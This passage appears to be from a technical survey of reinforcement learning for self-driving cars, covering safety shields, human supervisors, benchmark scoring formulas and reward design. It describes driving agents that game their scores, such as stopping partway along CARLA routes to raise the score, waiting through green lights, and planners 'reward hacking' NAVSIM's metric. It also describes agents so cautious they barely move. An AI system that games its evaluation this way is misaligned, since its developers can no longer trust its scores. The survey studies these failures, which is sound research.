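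The controller offers no guarantee because it may violate its collision constraints, at a penalty, when no plan satisfies them. This ensures that the optimisation always produces an answer, but it brings back the trade-off between safety and other goals when the car is already in danger. Wang's shield also loosens its constraints when no action satisfies them all, for example after an illegal cut-in, but it then tries to restore a safe gap as soon as possible. The other shields described above switch to a fallback instead.

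### What exactly is guaranteed?

The shields guarantee that the car will not cause a collision if several assumptions hold. Wang and Althoff call this guarantee "legal safety" when it assumes that everyone else obeys traffic law.

Shields assume accurate perception. The town study used exact positions and speeds, with nothing hidden from view, and left out pedestrians and cyclists. If two cars approach each other, each travelling at 25 metres per second, a delay of only 0.2 seconds puts them 10 metres closer than the shield's data show. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops shields that tolerate delayed observations and tests them in CARLA.

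The mathematical guarantee of a safe gap also depends on the assumed braking figures. Wang and Althoff assume that every vehicle can brake at 11.5 metres per second squared and that their own car reacts in 0.3 seconds. For two cars at 20 metres per second, their formula gives a safe gap of 6 metres, while the RSS examples gave 22 to 40. If the rear car can brake at only 8 metres per second squared, it needs 13.6 metres, so a car that kept the approved 6 could hit the one in front. Wang's earlier study set the reaction time to zero, so its formula requires no gap between two cars at the same speed.

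Finally, a shield that keeps a vehicle from causing collisions does not prevent all collisions, because other drivers may break the rules. When Wang and Althoff tested their shield with random actions, 11.5% of scenes ended in collisions that they attributed to other vehicles, though some of these are probably artefacts of log replay.

The car must also start from a safe position. Wang and Althoff removed about 16% of their scenes because the shield found no safe plan from the starting position. Human drivers had been in those positions on a real motorway, so either many of them were following too closely or the check is too strict. On a real road, such situations would arise whenever someone cut in. When the shield finds no new safe plan, Wang and Althoff's car continues with its last safe one, and when that runs out, it brakes or accelerates as hard as it can.

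### Why shielded cars stop

Predicted positions spread quickly. If a car can speed up or slow down by at most $a$, then after time $t$ it could be anywhere in a stretch of length

$$\left(vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2\right) - \left(vt - \tfrac{1}{2}at^2\right) = at^2$$

as long as it has not stopped or reached a speed limit. With $a$ at 8 metres per second squared, this is 8 metres after one second and 32 after two. In dense traffic, these stretches can fill most of the road. Assuming gentler braking and acceleration would shrink them, but then a driver who braked harder than the limit would be outside the prediction.

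Assuming that other drivers obey traffic rules also shrinks the predicted sets. The town study left out a fourth junction in Aachen because the shielded car mostly stopped there and could not reach its goal. The prediction ignored traffic lights, so cars facing a red light still counted as possible crossing traffic. Adding the lights to the prediction would let the car move, but the guarantee would then hold only if nobody ran a red light. Krasowski warns that if the safety requirement is loosely written, standing still may be the only action a shield can verify at a town junction.

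A shield of this kind might never allow the car to pass the slow lorry. If another car is following, it may legally close the space behind the lorry once the overtaking car pulls out, so the overtaking car can't count on being able to drop back. The shield then needs enough clear road for the whole six-second pass. That is 330 metres if it also allows for oncoming drivers going 20% over the 90 km/h limit, but the car in the lane-changing study could sense only 150 metres.

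A less strict shield allows actions that carry a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that blocks an action if, even with the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the chance of ever reaching a forbidden state exceeds a threshold. In a slippery grid world with lava, agents shielded with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% learned quickly with few violations, while an unshielded agent kept falling into the lava throughout training.

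Given the risks estimated earlier, a threshold of 0.1% would let the car pass the lorry with 600 metres of clear road but not with 200. Unlike an average cost limit, the threshold applies to each action separately, but small risks still add up. A car that took an independent 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 decisions would have a 63% chance of an accident.

### Policies that lean on their shields

A policy can become dependent on its shield. When Krasowski, Wang and Althoff removed the shield from their trained agents, the agents collided in 23–27% of test scenes, compared with about 1% for agents that had never had a shield. Wang also found that removing the shield raised collisions from zero to 29.3% of scenes, and that the car left the road in another 18.9%.

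The shielded agents had never experienced the consequences of dangerous actions. If the policy proposes full acceleration towards a stationary car and the shield brakes instead, the reward is the same as if the policy had proposed braking, so training does not discourage the bad proposal.

As a remedy, Wang subtracted reward in proportion to the size of each correction. With the shield removed, the resulting agent collided in 4.3% of scenes, close to the 3.1% for an agent trained without a shield. With the shield in place, the penalty lowered the rate of reaching the goal from 93% to 88% in replayed traffic but raised it from 69% to 82% in reactive traffic. Part of the lost progress in reactive traffic therefore came from how the policy had learned, not only from the shield's strictness.

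Depending on a shield that stays on is harmless only while the shield's assumptions hold. If the sensors miss a car, the shield allows actions that would hit it, and only the policy's own caution can prevent a collision. Removing the shield completely is a harsher test than one missed car, but it shows how little caution these policies had learned. Penalizing the policy for corrections has little downside and seems a sensible default.

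### A supervisor who takes the wheel

A human supervisor can block unsafe actions as a shield does, but without a formal model. An unsafe action is then one that the supervisor would stop. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used this definition for what they describe as the first demonstration of deep reinforcement learning driving a real car. The reward was the distance the car travelled before the safety driver took control. The car learned a simple driving task within a few episodes, with all the trial and error done on the vehicle using its on-board computer.

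This reward needs no crash penalty, because an intervention ends the drive. A parked car earns nothing, so the agent has a reason to move. The supervisor can also react to dangers that nobody programmed the system to handle, such as a ball rolling into the road. But the reward treats all interventions alike, whether the supervisor prevented a minor scrape or a fatal crash.

Later methods of training with human intervention let the supervisor take over, demonstrate a better action and hand control back, instead of only ending the drive. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) presents one such method, which learns without a reward function and is designed to minimize interventions. The work was done in the MetaDrive simulator, where a supervisor's mistake endangers nobody.

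Huang and colleagues start from the premise that human supervisors are unreliable, since people differ in driving skill and even experts get distracted or tired over long sessions. They warn that imperfect feedback can make training unstable or leave the policy worse than a rule-based one.

Timing is a problem even for an attentive supervisor. In the failed overtake, the car must start braking within two seconds of pulling out. A supervisor who needs one second to react must decide by the end of the first second, without knowing whether the policy is about to drop back by itself. A cautious supervisor may stop a policy that would have aborted safely, while a more trusting one may wait too long. Different supervisors therefore label the same driving differently, and the distance between interventions depends partly on how cautious the supervisor is. Disengagement statistics from real road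 tests have the same weakness.

Huang and colleagues address this problem by adding a conventional driving model, based on traffic-flow research, as a second source of advice. At each intervention, the system compares the human's action with the model's and carries out the one with the higher predicted value. This is meant to produce a policy that performs at least as well as the conventional model even when the human's advice is poor. However, learned networks predict these values, and their predictions are likely to be worst in rare emergencies, when a person may have noticed something that the traffic model leaves out.

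Human supervision also happens in real time, which limits how much driving a person can check. A person who watches a car for 100 hours at 50 km/h sees 5,000 km of driving, about a fifth of the distance per crash in the San Francisco figure. Krasowski and colleagues mention an earlier method that avoids this limit by training a second model to intervene as a human would. That model can monitor far more driving than any person, but it is trained on the same few emergencies that the human supervisors saw, including any in which they intervened too late.

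## Scores that multiply progress by safety

Most driving benchmarks multiply a progress score by a safety score. They measure how far the car got, then scale the result down for each violation. Progress cannot exceed 100%, so a car can't make up for a collision by driving further, as it could if the two scores were added. A hard penalty sets the score to zero or, in training, ends the episode, while a soft penalty only reduces the score or the reward.

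A multiplied score still implies an acceptable crash risk, and the method for finding it is the same as for a sum.

### What a collision costs in CARLA

CARLA calculates the driving score for each route as

$$\text{driving score} = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

Here $R$ is route completion, $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $c_j$ is the coefficient for that type. Version 2.1 has the coefficients given earlier for collisions and broken rules, such as 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, and two more that penalise slowness. One is 0.4 for staying stuck in a blocked scenario for four minutes. The other is up to 0.4, applied at each quarter of the route, for driving much slower than nearby traffic.

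These are all soft penalties, so a car that hits someone can carry on. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane halfway along the route, and the car can pass only by using the oncoming lane. If the car stops there for good, it scores 0.5. If it passes and finishes, it scores 1 without a collision and 0.59 if it hits an oncoming vehicle. A car that maximised this score would therefore pass even if that collision was certain. Hitting one pedestrian and finishing scores 0.5, the same as stopping.

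CARLA's score can also be higher for a car that crashes than for one that stays parked. A car that never moves scores 0, while one that hits a vehicle halfway along the route and stays there scores 0.29.

The penalty shrinks with each collision, which weakens the incentive to avoid the next one. The first vehicle collision takes 41% off the score, the second takes 29% off what is left, and the third takes 23% off what is left after that.

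### Stopping early for a higher score

The driving score in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* was also route completion times a penalty multiplier, but each infraction multiplied that multiplier by a fixed factor, such as 0.6 for a vehicle collision. At a steady rate of infractions, the multiplier therefore shrank exponentially with distance, while completion grew only linearly.

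Suppose an agent has four vehicle collisions per route, spread evenly. After a share $x$ of the route, its score is

$$x \times 0.6^{4x}$$

Finishing the route scores 0.13. Stopping after 49% scores 0.18, the highest value the agent can get. (If the collisions happen at random moments, the best point is 62%, and the gain is smaller: 0.23 against 0.20.)

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, reported this loophole and measured its effect. If infractions multiply the penalty by $I$ for every kilometre, the expected score is highest after

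$$-\frac{1}{\ln I}\ \text{kilometres}$$

This distance doesn't depend on route length. They estimated $I$ at 0.43 for their own agent, which gives a distance of 1.18 km on routes averaging more than 10 km.

They then programmed the agent to set its target speed to zero after a little over a kilometre. This did not change how well it drove, but it raised the agent's score on 20 long validation routes from 0.96 to 5.10 out of 100, even though the share of the distance completed fell from 69% to 11%.

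No strong entry on the 2.0 leaderboard completed more than about 18% of its routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them stopped early, whether by design or not. The figures fit that explanation, but an agent that got stuck after two kilometres would produce the same figures.

They proposed basing the penalty on infractions per kilometre instead of the total. CARLA's developers acknowledged that participants were looking for the best moment to stop, but chose a different fix, replacing the exponential penalty with the current formula in March 2025. With four vehicle collisions spread over the route, finishing now scores 0.26 and stopping at 49% scores 0.21. A score of the form $x/(1+kx)$ always rises with route completion $x$, so an agent that has infractions at a steady rate does best by finishing.

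Stopping before a particular hazard can still raise the expected score. A car that has completed 90% of the route without an infraction keeps a score of 0.9 if it stops. If it continues, it scores 1 without a collision and 0.59 with one, so stopping is better when the chance of a collision is above 24%. Stopping at that level of risk is sensible, though a careful driver would stop at a much lower one.

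### The price of progress in nuPlan and NAVSIM

nuPlan's closed-loop score combines hard penalties with a weighted average. With the weights that *CaRL* gives, it is

$$\text{CLS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot MP \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 4\,SL + 2\,C}{16}$$

The four multipliers check for at-fault collisions ($NC$), leaving the drivable area ($DAC$), driving in the wrong direction ($DDC$) and making too little progress ($MP$). The average covers time to collision ($TTC$), progress along the route ($EP$), keeping to the speed limit ($SL$) and comfort ($C$). Each term runs from 0 for failure to 1 for full marks.

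NAVSIM's score, called PDMS (Predictive Driver Model Score), has fewer terms:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

The symbols mean the same as in nuPlan's score, except that NAVSIM measures progress against an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone.

PDMS has no multiplier that penalizes too little progress. A car that stands still safely and comfortably scores $(5+0+2)/12$, or 0.58, the same as a car that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision check.

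Raising progress from half to full lifts PDMS from 0.79 to 1. If doing so brings a probability $p$ of an at-fault collision, the expected score is $1-p$, so the extra progress pays as long as $p$ is below 21%. Here are the same calculations for all three benchmarks:

| | CARLA 2.1 | nuPlan | NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked when it should be driving | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Half progress, no violations | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
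| Hits a vehicle halfway and stays there | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Collision risk worth taking for full instead of half progress | Any | 16% | 21% |

In PDMS, even one percentage point of progress offsets a collision risk of about 0.42%. A NAVSIM plan covers four seconds, or 40 metres at 10 metres per second. At that speed, a car that maximised PDMS would therefore accept one crash in 240 plans, or about every 10 km, to get 40 centimetres further in each plan.

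The score is somewhat stricter than this suggests, because risky driving also produces near misses, which the time-to-collision term penalizes. If near misses that fail the time-to-collision check are four times as common as crashes, the accepted crash risk for going from half to full progress falls from 21% to 8%.

The implied risk matters more when developers train a policy to maximise the score than when they only use it to rank planners.

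### The *CaRL* reward

*CaRL* uses a multiplied reward to train an agent from scratch. At each step, the agent receives

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in that step, and each $p_{t,i}$ is a soft penalty factor between 0 and 1. $T$ is a terminal penalty, which applies only when a violation ends the drive. A perfect drive earns 100 points in total.

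In CARLA, the soft penalties are:

| Behaviour | Factor applied to the progress reward |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Straying from the lane centre, outside junctions | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h over it |
| Being on course for a collision within one second | 0.5 for the next 50 seconds |
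| Breaking comfort limits | Between 0.5 and 1 for the next 50 seconds |

The comfort factor never drops to zero, because an untrained agent can't avoid jerky driving and would otherwise get no reward for moving.

Six events are hard penalties and end the drive: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, running a stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. $T$ is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the other four.

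The training routes in CARLA are 1 km long. A car that drives perfectly for half the route and then crashes therefore earns 50 − 1 = 49 points. A parked car earns 0, so this reward fails the parked-versus-crash test. The crash penalty cancels the reward for 10 metres of driving, compared with about 2 metres for CARLA's 2017 reward.

The paper keeps $T$ so small because a larger penalty would punish the agent for starting to drive early in training, when it still crashes all the time. $T$ mainly ranks violations. The agent is deterred from crashing by the loss of the rest of the route, which shrinks as the car gets closer to its destination. It loses 51 points for a crash at the halfway point and at most 2 for one in the last 10 metres.

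The reward makes the agent very cautious behind a slow lorry, where it does best to wait even if the oncoming lane is empty. Overtaking takes the car along 150 metres of that lane, where it earns nothing, so it loses 15 points on a 1 km route, while waiting loses none. Discounting favours faster progress, but the paper's discount factor of 0.99 does not change the choice.

If the lorry has broken down halfway along the route, the reward favours passing it even when a crash is very likely. Waiting earns nothing more, while passing takes the car along perhaps 25 metres of oncoming lane and then earns up to 47 points. Without discounting, passing is worthwhile unless the chance of a crash is above about 98%. With discounting, and at the agent's average speed of 16 km/h, the threshold is still around 75%.

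The reward needed a change for nuPlan, where every simulation lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. Agents that had finished had nothing left to lose, and the researchers found that training produced aggressive drivers who paid less attention to collisions. They added a survival bonus:

$$r_t^* = 0.4\,r_t + 0.6 \times \frac{100}{150}$$

The 150 is the number of steps in a simulation. A parked car now earns 60 points, while one that crashes halfway through the time and the route earns 49.6, so this version passes the parked-versus-crash test. However, driving still scores higher on average than parking, even if only about one drive in five succeeds.

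### Bigger batches and more data

The main experiment in *CaRL* compares this reward with the one from Roach, an earlier reinforcement learning agent for CARLA. Roach's reward is a sum of terms for matching the speed, position and direction that a set of hand-written rules recommends. The researchers trained agents on 10 million steps with each reward, using five random seeds. They also varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of steps that each update of the network averages over. The table gives driving scores out of 100 under the older, exponential formula:

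| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| *CaRL* | 21 | 38 |

With large batches, the Roach reward led agents to stay parked on many routes, since a parked car scores well for position and direction. By the end of training, they had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. Even with small batches, some agents learned to wait at green lights until the next red, because they received reward for standing still at a red light.

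Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. The researchers increased the mini-batch size to 16,384 and training from 10 million steps to 300 million, almost a year of driving. The driving score rose from 31 to 64. (The 31 is lower than the 38 in the table because they had also changed what the agent sees.) Their reproduction of Roach scored 22, and a planner with hand-written rules for CARLA's scenarios scored 73.

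If the paper uses the same unit as CARLA's result files, the trained agent had 0.36 vehicle collisions per kilometre, or about one every 2.8 km. That is far less often than the one every 10 metres that its reward would allow, but far more often than a human driver collides.

The experiment shows that one summed reward failed with large batches, not that sums fail in general. The paper's nuPlan results include a counterexample. The researchers trained a second agent with twice as much data and a reward that added time to collision, speed and comfort to progress, using nuPlan's weights. Its closed-loop score in replayed traffic was 93.9, compared with 91.3 for the first agent. Such a reward can also favour staying parked, but nuPlan starts each car at the speed of the recorded human driver, so the agent has to drive from the first moment. In CARLA, the researchers found that the same kind of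 reward made performance worse.

Most of the 2.6-point gain had little to do with collisions. The comfort component rose from 89.1 to 97.1, while the collision component slipped from 97.4 to 97.2. The tuned agent scored slightly higher overall than the replayed human drive, which got 93.5 with nuPlan's standard controller, but the human drive scored higher on collisions, at 98.8.

### Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own score

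Many planners tested on NAVSIM first learn to imitate recorded human driving, then train by reinforcement learning with the benchmark's score as the reward. For each scene, the model proposes several four-second paths and the simulator scores them. Training then makes the paths that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Because the score multiplies progress by safety, a path that hits something scores zero, whether the collision is a gentle bump or a head-on crash. If every path in the group hits something, none of them beats the average, and the model learns nothing from the scene.

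Practice raises the scores. *DriveFine* (Dang, Ang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on groups of ten paths, and its PDMS rose from 86.7 to 89.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. Its progress score rose from 81.6 to 85.1 and its score for staying on the road from 95.2 to 96.9, but its collision score rose only from 98.0 to 98.3. The recorded human drivers have a PDMS of 94.8. By October 2026, the best planners were close to that, with *PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reporting 93.8.

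Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, tried to reward progress without rewarding risk. Their model first plans a path, and a second network then corrects the positions along it. In the last stage of training that network, they added a bonus to the usual score:

$$R' = \text{PDMS} + \mathbb{1}[NC = DAC = TTC = C = 1] \cdot EP\,(2 - EP)$$

The bracket equals 1 if the path passes every safety and comfort check, and 0 otherwise. Progress therefore adds to a path's score only if the path passes them all.

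This safety gate greatly increases the penalty for near misses. Failing the time-to-collision check at full progress now loses 71% of the reward, compared with 42% under plain PDMS. The bonus also flattens out near full progress, which halves the collision risk worth taking for the last percentage point. But the risk worth taking to go from half to full progress barely changes, rising from 21% to 23%, because the bonus also makes full progress more valuable.

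In the test, the gate made almost no difference. PDMS was 88.84 with the bonus, 88.72 with the bonus doubled, and 88.74 after the same amount of training with no bonus. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could easily be noise.

Ma and colleagues also tried subtracting an extra penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. When they applied it to the network that corrects the car's heading, the number of test scenes with a collision, out of 12,146, fell from 204 to 201, but the number in which the car left the road rose from 497 to 522. Applying it to the position network didn't reduce the average number of failures either. A heavier penalty probably didn't help because the model couldn't predict which of its paths would fail in new scenes.

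### Signs that models exploit the score

A model exploits a score if it gains points without driving better. The clearest evidence of this comes from Dang and colleagues, who checked how fine-tuning planners on PDMS affected NAVSIM's extended score. The extended score adds traffic lights, lane keeping, driving direction and a stricter comfort test. Planners that produce a path by gradually removing noise from a random one gained on PDMS but dropped significantly on the extended score. Planners that produce a path as a series of tokens, as a language model produces text, gained on both.

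The researchers call the drop reward hacking, but they also blame it on the planners losing knowledge from earlier training. Either would produce this pattern. A lower extended score doesn't necessarily mean more crashes, since the planner may just have become jerkier. The researchers' own model belongs to the token group, so they had an interest in the comparison. Still, the result shows that PDMS can rise while aspects of driving it doesn't measure get worse.

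PDMS also ignores solid lines and whether the car is going the right way. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that should move right to enter a side road but still gets a high score if it drives safely straight on.

A riskier model can rank higher even when no one is exploiting the score. When Ma and colleagues ran their model and an existing one, AutoVLA, on the same test, theirs had a higher PDMS (88.8 against 88.0). It made more progress and left the road less often, but it scored worse on collisions (98.4 against 99.0) and time to collision (95.3 against 96.9). The difference in PDMS is within the margin of error, but a developer choosing by PDMS would still have picked the model with more collisions.

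One response is to replace the formula with a model that learns to score paths. Chen and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to rate a path on the PDMS components and two new ones, route following and compliance with traffic law. They used its ratings to fine-tune three planners, and PDMS rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points in all three. The strongest planner's collision component improved from 97.2 to 98.2.

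The judge also makes mistakes. On 5,000 test samples, its collision ratings were right 81% of the time. It scored 98% on legality, but those labels came from a larger AI model, so the figure measures agreement between two models. Anyone can work out from the PDMS formula which risks the score rewards, but developers have to test a learned judge to find its errors. A planner trained on the judge's ratings may learn to exploit those errors before developers find them.

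## Excessive caution, urgency and adjustable driving styles

An agent can also earn a good safety score by hardly driving. *DriveMind* compares 15 reward designs in CARLA, two of which only penalise collisions. The agents trained on those two averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h and scored 1% for route completion. The slower agent covered less than five metres per drive. Longer training would probably not have helped, because a parked car already avoids the only thing these rewards penalise.

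An agent trained with such a reward can still learn to drive if something else makes it move. *CaRL* discusses an earlier method by Lu and colleagues that penalised only collisions and leaving the road. Their agent drove because it also learned from recordings of human driving, and because it trained in log replay, where a parked car gets hit. In reactive traffic, the best policy under this reward would have been to stay parked.

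The *DriveMind* comparison measures collisions by the average speed at impact. The best result, 0.003 km/h, came from an agent that barely moved, averaging 0.20 km/h with a success rate of zero.

A reward for speed gets an overly cautious car moving, but it can also make the car less safe. One agent, LORD, learned from a penalty for states that resembled descriptions of bad outcomes, and it averaged 0.17 km/h. A version that also took speed into account averaged 18.9 km/h, but its collision speed rose from 0.02 to 2.8 km/h and a third of its drives failed. The agent that *DriveMind* proposes drove slightly faster, at 19.4 km/h, yet completed 97% of its drives without a collision.

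### Waiting at green lights

Under the Roach reward, some agents learned to wait at green lights because standing still at a red light earns the maximum speed reward. CARLA's lights often stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so an agent that waits through a green light soon earns the maximum again.

This is most attractive to an agent that drives badly. Suppose the light is red 80% of the time, the reward is 1 per step for the right speed and 0 for standing at a green light, and a crash ends the drive. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the values of waiting forever and of driving with a crash probability $q$ at each step are roughly

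$$V_{\text{wait}} = \frac{0.8}{1-\gamma} = 80, \qquad V_{\text{drive}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

The two are equal when $q$ is about 0.0025, or one crash every 40 seconds at ten steps a second. An agent that crashes more often than that does better by waiting, and agents usually crash that often early in training.

Many of the training runs in *CaRL* eventually got past this stage, but the habit did not disappear entirely. One fully trained agent approached a green light at 4 metres per second, slowed to 3, and sped up to 5 once it had passed. The researchers presume it was trying to arrive after the light turned red. Their own reward avoids the problem because waiting earns nothing.

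### When hesitation endangers others

Stopping is safe only where other drivers expect it. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, 50 metres (two seconds) apart. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared for no visible reason, and the rear car can brake at 6 at most. The driver behind must start braking within about 1.5 seconds to avoid a crash, and a surprised driver can easily take longer.

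*CaRL* criticises the Roach setup for causing stops like this. Roach's route planner sets lane changes at fixed points, and training ends the drive if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the planned lane. If another vehicle is in the way at that point, the agent has to stop and wait, even on a highway. The researchers call this dangerous because it disrupts traffic and can lead to rear-end collisions. Roach also often changed lanes at the planned point without stopping and hit the other vehicle.

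Accelerating too gently can also cause a crash. In one of the failures that *CaRL* illustrates, the agent tried to escape a car running a red light by moving into the oncoming lane, but it picked up speed too slowly and the car hit it from behind.

A hesitant car can also block the road. In the Tartu study, Sisask and colleagues found that their policies got stuck in 17% of CARLA scenarios. Some of these were the standoffs with oncoming cars described earlier. In others, the policy stopped halfway through a tight turn it had room to complete. The researchers suspect that its training included no such turns.

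Cost functions mostly miss the harm that hesitation does to others. If a car stops in the middle of a junction and two others crash while avoiding it, MetaDrive's cost is 0, because the function checks only the ego vehicle's contacts. CARLA does penalise slow driving and getting stuck, but by the same amount whether or not anyone was in danger.

### Where urgency comes from

Many driving agents hurry even when no reward mentions speed, because of the discount factor. Cornelisse and colleagues, who trained policies by self-play with and without human data, gave 1 point for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They used a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second. Over 10 and 30 seconds, rewards therefore shrink to

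$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37, \qquad 0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

Arriving 10 seconds later cuts the arrival reward to 37% of its value, which encourages the agent to hurry. A crash 30 seconds ahead counts for only 5% of its full penalty, so the agent also gives little weight to crashes that far ahead.

The policies trained without human data took 38 steps on average to finish a drive, and those trained with it took 64. At the start of the drive, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 is worth 0.53. If rushing leads to a crash halfway through with probability $p$, and the slower drive is perfectly safe, rushing pays when

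$$0.68\,(1-p) - 0.83\,p > 0.53$$

This holds for any crash risk below about 10%. The agent would accept a one-in-ten chance of crashing to save 2.6 seconds.

The discount factor changes this a great deal. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used a factor of 0.999 and training steps of 0.3 seconds in Gigaflow, their self-play simulator. The last row below applies the same rewards of 1 and −1 to both settings.

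| | 0.99 per 0.1 s | 0.999 per 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Value left in an arrival reward after a 10 s delay | 37% | 97% |
| Weight of a crash 30 s ahead | 5% | 90% |
| Crash risk worth taking to arrive in 3.8 s instead of 6.4 s | 10% | 0.4% |

Some designers rely on this urgency. *CaRL* has no reward for arriving sooner because, its researchers say, the discount factor already provides one.

Even the weaker discounting in Gigaflow matters at traffic lights. Suppose a car has 3 points of reward ahead of it and would lose 0.3 for running a red light. Waiting 10 seconds would reduce the discounted value of the reward ahead by about 0.1, so the car waits. Waiting a minute would reduce it by 0.54, so running the light would earn more. To prevent this, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to 10 seconds in training. They also switched off a small time penalty whenever the car stood still.

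The trained policies then waited at much longer red lights in the benchmarks because they react to the present scene and had never experienced a long red light. An agent trained with realistic lights would need a larger penalty or weaker discounting to behave equally well.

### Slow driving and fewer collisions

If urgency causes crashes, slower agents should have fewer of them. *CaRL* offers some evidence for this by comparing its trained agent with PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules. PDM-Lite averaged 12.5 km/h, compared with 16.4 km/h for the trained agent, and had half as many vehicle collisions. *CaRL* suggests that PDM-Lite's low speed may have helped.

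The table adds two other planners from the same test. Collisions and slow-driving penalties are presumably per kilometre.

| Planner | Driving score | Route completion | Vehicle collisions | Slow-driving penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite, hand-written rules | 73 | 100% | 0.18 | 7.67 |
| PlanT, trained to imitate PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% | 0.43 | 3.18 |
| *CaRL*, reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% | 0.36 | 1.71 |
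| Roach, reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% | 2.42 | 7.12 |

Speed is only one of several differences between PDM-Lite and the trained agent. PDM-Lite has special rules for some hazards, and it reads the type and settings of each upcoming hazard from the benchmark, which no car on a real road could do. PlanT learned to copy PDM-Lite without this information and had more vehicle collisions than the faster *CaRL* agent. This suggests that the information mattered, although PlanT may simply have copied badly. Roach had almost as many slow-driving penalties as PDM-Lite but 13 times as many vehicle collisions, so driving slowly isn't enough to prevent collisions.

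The nine-point gap in driving score also has more to do with route completion than with safety. PDM-Lite completed every route, while the trained agent often took a wrong turn. Researchers would have to run one policy at several speeds on the same routes to isolate the effect of speed.

### One policy, many driving styles

Reward conditioning makes that kind of comparison possible. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew new reward weights for every car at the start of each training drive and gave the car its own weights as part of its input. A collision, for example, subtracted

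$$\alpha + 0.1\,|v|$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3. Reaching a waypoint or the final goal earned 1 point. At 10 metres per second, a crash therefore lost the most reckless cars one goal's worth of reward and the most careful cars four. Other weights covered red lights, leaving the road, comfort and position in the lane. One network learned to drive under all of these weights, and a user can choose a style afterwards by typing in the numbers.

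Cars could not see one another's weights, so a car approaching a junction could not tell whether another was likely to obey red lights and had to learn to handle both kinds. The researchers made the traffic harder to handle by having up to 5% of cars occasionally overlook other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply at random.

Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate that it cost less than 5 dollars per million kilometres, which comes to at most about 8,000 dollars. In a long test after training, the policy averaged 17.5 years of driving and more than 3 million km between incidents, meaning collisions or leaving the road. That is more than three times the distance between police-reported crashes in the United States.

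The test conditions were favourable. All 50 cars in each simulated world had the highest weights on collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The researchers also removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, had the cars make decisions more often, and had each car treat itself as 10 cm larger on every side. The result therefore shows how rarely careful copies of one policy hit each other. Among the rule-driven cars in Waymax, the same training led to five collisions that the researchers judged avoidable in about 98 hours of driving, or one every 20 hours. Waymax scenes begin in the middle of real traffic and are harder than average, but that alone is unlikely to explain a collision rate several thousand times higher.

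The researchers tried 200 random settings of the weights on nuPlan scenes and looked for the weights that best explained the differences in the paths. The top six concerned position in the lane, how closely the car had to approach its goal, comfort, and alignment with the road. The collision weight was not among them, which is consistent with the earlier point that even a modest collision penalty is enough in ordinary traffic.

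*CaRL* argues that conditioning may take more training, because the network has to learn many policies at once, and that someone still has to find good weights afterwards. Its agent scored 93.1 on nuPlan with reactive traffic after a billion steps, while the Gigaflow policy scored 93.8 after a trillion. But Gigaflow never trained on nuPlan, so the comparison understates what the extra training achieved.

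### What the weights did in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues reproduced the method on a smaller scale. In their reward, described earlier, each car has a collision weight $C$ between 0 and 1. At 15 metres per second, the penalty for a collision is at most 2.5 points, which equals the reward for ten waypoints. The waypoints are about five seconds apart and a car has at most eight, so the most careful driver, with $C$ at 1, loses more in a crash than a full set is worth. If the crash ends the drive, the car also loses any reward it would have collected afterwards. A driver with $C$ at 0.1 loses the reward for one waypoint in the same crash, and the drive goes on.

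The researchers recorded which cars collided near the end of training. Cars with $C$ below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of all pairs of cars include one. In 8% of collisions both cars were below 0.1, compared with 1% of pairs. If the 49% includes those cases, the collision rates work out as follows:

| Pair of cars | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Relative collision rate |
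|---|---|---|---|
| Neither below 0.1 | 81% | 51% | 1 |
| One below 0.1 | 18% | 41% | 3.6 |
| Both below 0.1 | 1% | 8% | 13 |

When one car had a very low weight, the other car's weight made little difference, so driving carefully gave little protection against a reckless driver. Raising the weight for leaving the road above 0.25 did not change how often cars left it.

A setting can also make a car careful only about things the reward covers. Even with every penalty weight at its maximum in the CARLA tests, the better of the two policies had three collisions while passing another vehicle in the oncoming lane. In separate tests on the Tartu map, it stopped for pedestrians waiting at a crossing only 39% of the time. The reward has no term for letting pedestrians cross, so no choice of weights would reward the policy for doing so.

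### Half an hour of human driving

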